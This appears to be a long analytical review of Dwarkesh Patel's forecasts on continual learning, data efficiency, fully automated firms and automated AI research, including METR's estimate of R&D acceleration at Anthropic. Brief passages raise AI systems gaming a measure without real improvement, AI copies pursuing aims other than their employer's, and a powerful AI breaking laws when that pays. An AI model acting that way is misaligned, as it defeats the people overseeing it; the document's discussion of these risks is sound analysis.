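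Greenblatt also compared training runs with the human brain, which performs perhaps 3e23 FLOPs in a lifetime. A training run of 1e27 FLOPs uses more than 3,000 times as much, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person, with no more computation for each example, would quickly become vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI research to be fully automated before then, by models that make up for poor learning with enormous amounts of practice.

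In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called much of Patel's trouble with the editing tools a "Skill Issue". He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save a collection of them and include it in every prompt. A programmer can likewise protect an improvement by explaining it in a code comment. Mowshowitz also argued that taxes break down into small steps that are easy to check, and that human accountants aren't hard to match (his own, at a prestigious firm, once forgot to include his city tax). He would have bet against Patel on both dates.

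These workarounds are sensible, and Greenblatt agreed that simple extra training would probably fix the models' problems with the podcasting tasks. But someone has to notice each lesson, write it down and decide when the model needs it, and Patel's complaint was that models, unlike good employees, don't do this for themselves. Mowshowitz himself thought he would need a team to get it all working. By early 2026, when he spoke to Amodei, Patel had raised his rating of the models' clip selection to about seven out of ten. That November, he said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

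### Training one skill at a time

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that the labs' spending didn't fit with what many people in the industry were saying, which was that AGI was a few years away. The labs were paying for practice environments that taught models to use particular software. He thought this would be a waste if models could soon learn on the job, because they would then pick up Excel the way a new employee does. And if models weren't going to learn that way soon, he didn't think AGI was coming soon either.

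He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who saw a return to the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies now pay specialists to write out examples for models to imitate, much as they used to pay them to turn their thinking into code.

Patel's best example was a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why anyone employs a biologist. Each lab has its own small peculiarities, such as how it prepares slides, and nobody can profitably build a training pipeline for each one. A job involves a hundred judgements like the biologist's every day, and they change from one day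 to the next.

His opponents answered that the labs only needed to train an AI researcher. A million copies of an "automated Ilya", named after Sutskever, could then work out how to make AI learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also pointed out that an automated Sutskever would not need to make PowerPoint slides, so labs that trained models to make them must have expected to have to teach such skills one by one.

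The spending on training environments is weaker evidence than he suggested. An environment that pays for itself within a year is worth building even if a much better learner arrives in two, and the income helps to pay for the research that might produce one. A lab that shared Amodei's hunch of one to three years would sensibly build environments and do that research. Patel also conceded that it makes sense to teach skills like using a browser once and share them among all the copies. The environments show that labs weren't counting on a human-like learner within months, but they reveal little about whether one might arrive by 2028.

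In the same essay, Patel dismissed as "cope" the idea that AI was ready to transform the economy and that companies were simply slow to adopt it. Borrowing an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, and that an AI with human abilities would be even easier to take on. It could read a company's entire Slack in minutes, and an employer who had tested one copy would know what the next was like. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would be willing to spend trillions on AI that could replace them. Since the labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that, he concluded that the models weren't good enough.

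His estimate of the gap is somewhat too large. By the end of 2025 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $9–10 billion a year, roughly a three-thousandth of $30 trillion, so the shortfall was about three and a half orders of magnitude even before counting its competitors. That is still enormous, and the argument does establish that true AGI would spread quickly. But habit and caution may still be part of why companies are slow to adopt weaker systems. Companies also need time to reorganise their work around what AI does well, which one reply collected by Mowshowitz raised as a possible alternative to making AI resemble human labour.

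Patel also thought people were using the prestige of pretraining, which has very regular scaling laws, to make claims about RLVR, for which no such laws were publicly known. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computation to produce a gain similar to that from one GPT generation to the next. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make this look too pessimistic, at least where computers can check the answers.

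He expected some lab to release a first, limited form of continual learning in 2026 and its competitors to copy it soon after. He thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He also thought that by 2030 AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars but would still not have automated all knowledge work.

### A million times more data

Patel tried to measure the weakness in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour has taken in around 200 million by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he called close to a millionfold difference. That ratio fits the upper end of his range; at the lower end, ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times a person's total.

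One common objection is that evolution did our pretraining. Patel replied that the human genome is about three gigabytes and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while a large model's parameters take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model. It more likely found good settings for learning. Another objection is that people also take in a huge amount of visual and auditory data. But people born blind or deaf miss much of that data and are just as intelligent.

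A third possibility is that larger models will close the gap, because they do learn more from each token. Here the scaling laws allow a calculation. Researchers describe a model's loss with the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would have no middle term. It could therefore reach the same loss with a larger final term, which means with less data. For a model that started with an efficient balance of size and data, the saving is a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a saving of about 8.5 times. Patel rounds it to ten. Either way it is tiny beside a gap of thousands or millions, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

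The comparison is less exact than the arithmetic makes it seem. Models learn to predict text, which people are very bad at, and nobody knows how much a person would have to read to match a model's loss. The Believer of 2023 had also pointed out that much of a model's training data is irrelevant junk from online shops. A small fall in loss might also make a model much faster at learning new tasks, which the equation doesn't cover.

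Patel's stronger evidence comes from after pretraining, when models have already been trained on trillions of tokens. For each new skill, AI developers still hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times. An experienced programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. The previous November, Sutskever had similarly complained that models generalise poorly.

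By this time Patel was less sure that models' need for so much training data mattered commercially. Nobody would train a human programmer who had to read every public program on GitHub first, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The labs' growing revenue suggested that there was a great deal of money in automating common tasks. He still thought many jobs involved too many unfamiliar problems for this kind of advance training to work, and said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

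He then worked with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, to test how much of the recent progress had come from data (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 1e19 FLOPs. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because comparing loss would have been misleading when each collection involves a different prediction task.

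At the largest size, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. With the 2025 text, a model could reach a given score using about a twelfth of the computation it needed with the 2019 text. Patel and Han report that the gain from data was 3.24 times as large. Since efficiency gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them in orders of magnitude. Data contributed about 1.1 and models about 0.6, so data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the progress. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, with their separate effects explaining 88% of the variation in scores.

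Millidge had argued for this a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most software progress may come from better data. The experiment is useful because it varies the data and the model separately, but at 1e19 FLOPs it is a hundred-millionth the size of the run that Greenblatt expected in 2025. Small models have little room to store what they learn, so careful data selection helps them more than it helps large ones.

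Improvements to models, by contrast, tend to help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves only about 10% in a run of 1e20 FLOPs but makes a run of 1e25 FLOPs four times as efficient. Patel and Han acknowledge that much research on models has gone into making large training runs possible at all, since they can become unstable or run out of memory. Their experiment could hardly detect the benefit of that research.

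The study's tests are another limitation. In 2023 Patel's Skeptic mocked multiple-choice benchmarks for rewarding memory, and text that developers select as informative may help a small model with such questions. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and doesn't test whether synthetic data can enlarge a text collection without harming the model. It is decent evidence of how small models improved at answering easy questions, but only suggestive about the systems Patel makes forecasts about.

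Greenblatt saw that the result did not necessarily mean slow progress. Much of the improvement in data came from trying different ways of filtering it and measuring what happened, which automated researchers could do very quickly. Patel had come to agree by November 2026, when he cited the study to defend his new forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He said the gains in data had come mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, and that machine-learning researchers can work on both without being experts in anything else.

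## What does he expect when AI runs firms and does AI research?

In January 2025 Patel tried to work out what a company would look like if AI did every job, including the chief executive's. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, assumes that AI can already do basically anything a person can. He was only 25% sure that the picture was roughly right. He thought even people who expected human-level AI soon were imagining a very smart assistant for everyone and missing what digital workers could do together.

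### A company with one mind

His running example is Google under its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google can't hire a second Jeff Dean, one of its most celebrated engineers, but it could run a million copies of an AI with the same skill and judgement. It could also afford to train that AI far more deeply than any person is trained, because the cost would be spread across all the copies. Google might also copy a whole small team that had worked well together and put the copies to work on a thousand projects at once.

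Patel expected copying to change management even more. Pichai can't personally oversee Google's 200,000 employees, but an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. Its copies could plan each product, review code, answer customers and negotiate deals.

The copies would also pool what they learned, without the years people often need to teach someone a job. Pichai knows his company largely through filtered reports, whereas a central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", could absorb everything its copies had seen. They might send it written summaries, pass it their internal representations, or have their lessons edited into its parameters.

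Google would then want to spend a great deal on the central manager's thinking, perhaps $100 billion a year. Patel imagines the manager considering whether to buy eBay to challenge Amazon. It simulates three years of the market and the regulators' response, then uses its remaining five minutes of data-centre time to evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies. At $100 billion a year, five minutes cost about $950,000, or less than $1,000 per strategy, which is little compared with the cost of a bad acquisition. If Google bought eBay, copies could negotiate the deal, run the new business and send what they learned back to the central manager.

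The last mechanism is selection. The writer Gwern Branwen had asked why excellent companies don't multiply until every firm descends from one of them, and answered that companies are made of people and can't reproduce. An automated firm could reproduce, so if the eBay division did well, Google could copy it, including its staff and habits, and start another business from the copy.

Patel expected such firms to grow much larger than today's. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist to avoid the costs of arranging everything on the open market, and identical copies could communicate with each other very easily. But Patel didn't think a single firm would necessarily take over the whole economy, because a company's internal plans stop matching reality unless profits and losses correct them.

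The weakest part of the essay is its claim that copying eliminates the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than their employer's interests. Identical copies may agree with each other and still not serve Google's interests. If the original has poor judgement or the wrong aims, so do all 30,000 managers, and the people who might have objected no longer work there. The company would eventually suffer in the market for the mistake, but Patel himself describes market feedback as slow. He also concedes that shareholders would face a worse version of the problem, since the AI would know everything about the company and they would know almost nothing.

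Patel followed this in May 2025 with an essay titled *Give AIs a stake in the future*. Such a policy is attractive because an AI with property to lose has a reason to uphold the laws that protect everyone's property. That reason lasts only while the AI gains more from those laws than it could get by breaking them, so it is least dependable for the most powerful systems.

### From mathematics to AI research

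The essay on firms takes AGI as given. Patel's November 2026 essay explains how it would be built, and argues that AI itself could do most of the work. He changed his mind over about three months of arguing with people on and off the podcast. On 11 September he released a discussion with the researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill about what was happening at the frontier. In his interview with Noam Brown, released six days later, he asked what the surge in mathematics implied for automated AI research.

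Patel's argument starts with mathematics because computers can check many of its answers. He recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. By early 2026 they were solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although it was still possible to suspect that nobody had tried very hard on those. Then they solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

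The philosopher Toby Ord objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but argues that those abilities may matter less than people assumed, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

He thinks they matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and inventing topology was worth more to them than solving any number of isolated puzzles. An AI lab mostly wants a training method that works, even if nobody can explain it. Working through thousands of well-defined questions is therefore of limited value in mathematics but would be enormously valuable to a lab.

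His example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to carry information across long sequences and do more of the training in parallel. A tireless system that knew all the related work might have combined these ideas sooner. This is plausible, but hindsight makes the right combination look easier to find than it was. An automated researcher in 2015 would also have used computing power to test many combinations that failed.

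AI research has checks of its own. Developers can measure a model's loss on text they kept out of its training, and the goal of pretraining is to lower that loss. In his replies to readers, Patel suggests other measures that don't depend on any one method of building AI. Developers could time how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or test whether a model trained only on information available up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

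Discoveries that improve one such measure tend to help elsewhere. Researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now work in many other fields.

Patel concludes from this that AI will match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expects a year of automated research to produce as much progress as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The resulting systems, perhaps a successor to GPT-7 or GPT-8, would be general in the way people are and would soon surpass them. This would mean superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

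In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to give AI that ability. He has since reversed that view, and now thinks a narrow system can do AI research because so much of it consists of problems with measurable answers. Kokotajlo based his own forecast on much the same idea in 2025. Patel's view of the models themselves has changed much less, and he still says they are worse than people at almost everything.

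Continual learning may be harder to measure than Patel's other examples. Researchers can score an AI on a new video game in an afternoon, but they need six months to find out whether an AI video editor improves over six months, unless they find a quicker test that predicts the result.

The compressed year would also require much better methods. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Patel is imagining about six years of progress in one. If training computation grew fourfold a year over that period, it grew about 4,000-fold in total, but one year at that rate supplies only a factor of four. Better methods would have to make up the remaining factor of about 1,000, on top of matching all the improvements in methods from those six years. Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity apply directly to this requirement.

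A related worry is that some improvements work well only in very large training runs. If so, part of the apparent past progress in methods came from having more chips, and it wouldn't continue if the number of chips stayed fixed. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the figures much. He asks labs to publish the data that would settle the question.

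Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong. Three or four such runs fit in a year, one after another, and going from GPT-3 to GPT-6 takes three steps. Patel's schedule is therefore possible, but it leaves little time for a failed run.

### How much faster AI research has become

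METR's report on Anthropic is Patel's best evidence that the process has begun. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

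METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Patel's compressed year would require roughly six times the average pace since GPT-3.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3. He puts more weight on the fact that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep the pace from rising further.

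Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

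In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*, the Associated Press journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and tokens. They also report that Anthropic invited the team in while preparing to sell shares to the public. It isn't obvious which result would have suited Anthropic better, because a company preparing to sell shares might like to look fast, but Amodei was also calling for the whole industry to slow down that September.

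Patel also cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. Leading means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack and other documents. Claude then investigated how people did them, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated each kind of task. It rated none as fully autonomous, and over 90% of the work as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

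Claude was therefore grading itself. The share of work it leads also doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, if Claude made that 26% instantaneous and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the work people and Claude do together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor figures like these.

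His third piece of evidence comes from OpenAI, where the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. They evidently find the agents useful, but spending doesn't directly measure how much more research they finished, and the figure excludes the other 90% of researchers.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI can help build its successors without making the whole lab much faster. At the least, heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee a doubling like Anthropic's.

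A backlog of human ideas, combined with computing power that OpenAI hadn't previously put into a larger run, could explain the recent steep fall in the company's pretraining loss without any automated research. gw points to the widespread belief that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one.

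Mowshowitz had another reason to be surprised that METR's report changed so many forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months, and he thought people should have revised their views then. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Objections and replies

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) made a sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, more than five weeks before METR reported. METR's estimate is a partial answer to the question in his title, but twice the usual progress on well-defined tasks at one company is still far from an explosion.

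The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much of what Patel says about speed. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models dramatically different in nature. He expects good ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over their execution. Patel's transformer example partly answers this, because it suggests that persistence and wide reading can produce some of those ideas. They disagree most about whether human-like learning can be reached the same way or needs a more original idea.

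Many of Patel's readers objected too. One who used AI at work every day said he saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel replied that he would expect this. He had spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning makes models less productive, and well-defined coding is a small fraction of an IT sector that he puts at 1% of the economy. AI research could speed up greatly while most office workers noticed little. If he is right, daily experience can't refute the forecast, and most people will have to rely on the labs and their evaluators for early evidence.

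Cindy Wu replied on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part, which was turning a vague goal like intelligence into a number. A system trained to raise that number may find ways to do so without becoming more intelligent. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as loss on held-out text.

That measure is hard to fake if developers keep the text out of training, but it is narrower than he makes it sound. By 2023, Amodei had found that he couldn't predict when a model would learn arithmetic, even with a precise forecast of the loss. Patel's video-game test is closer to the ability he thinks models lack, though developers would need a steady supply of unfamiliar games to keep models from being trained for it.

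Wu also argued that better measures are no use without data and practice environments to train on. Patel relied here on his pretraining study, for which he had spent between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000 on computing. If machine-learning researchers can improve data by themselves, AI that does their job could do the same. But the study left out the skills that labs teach after pretraining with the help of hired experts, and an automated AI researcher wouldn't necessarily know what those experts know.
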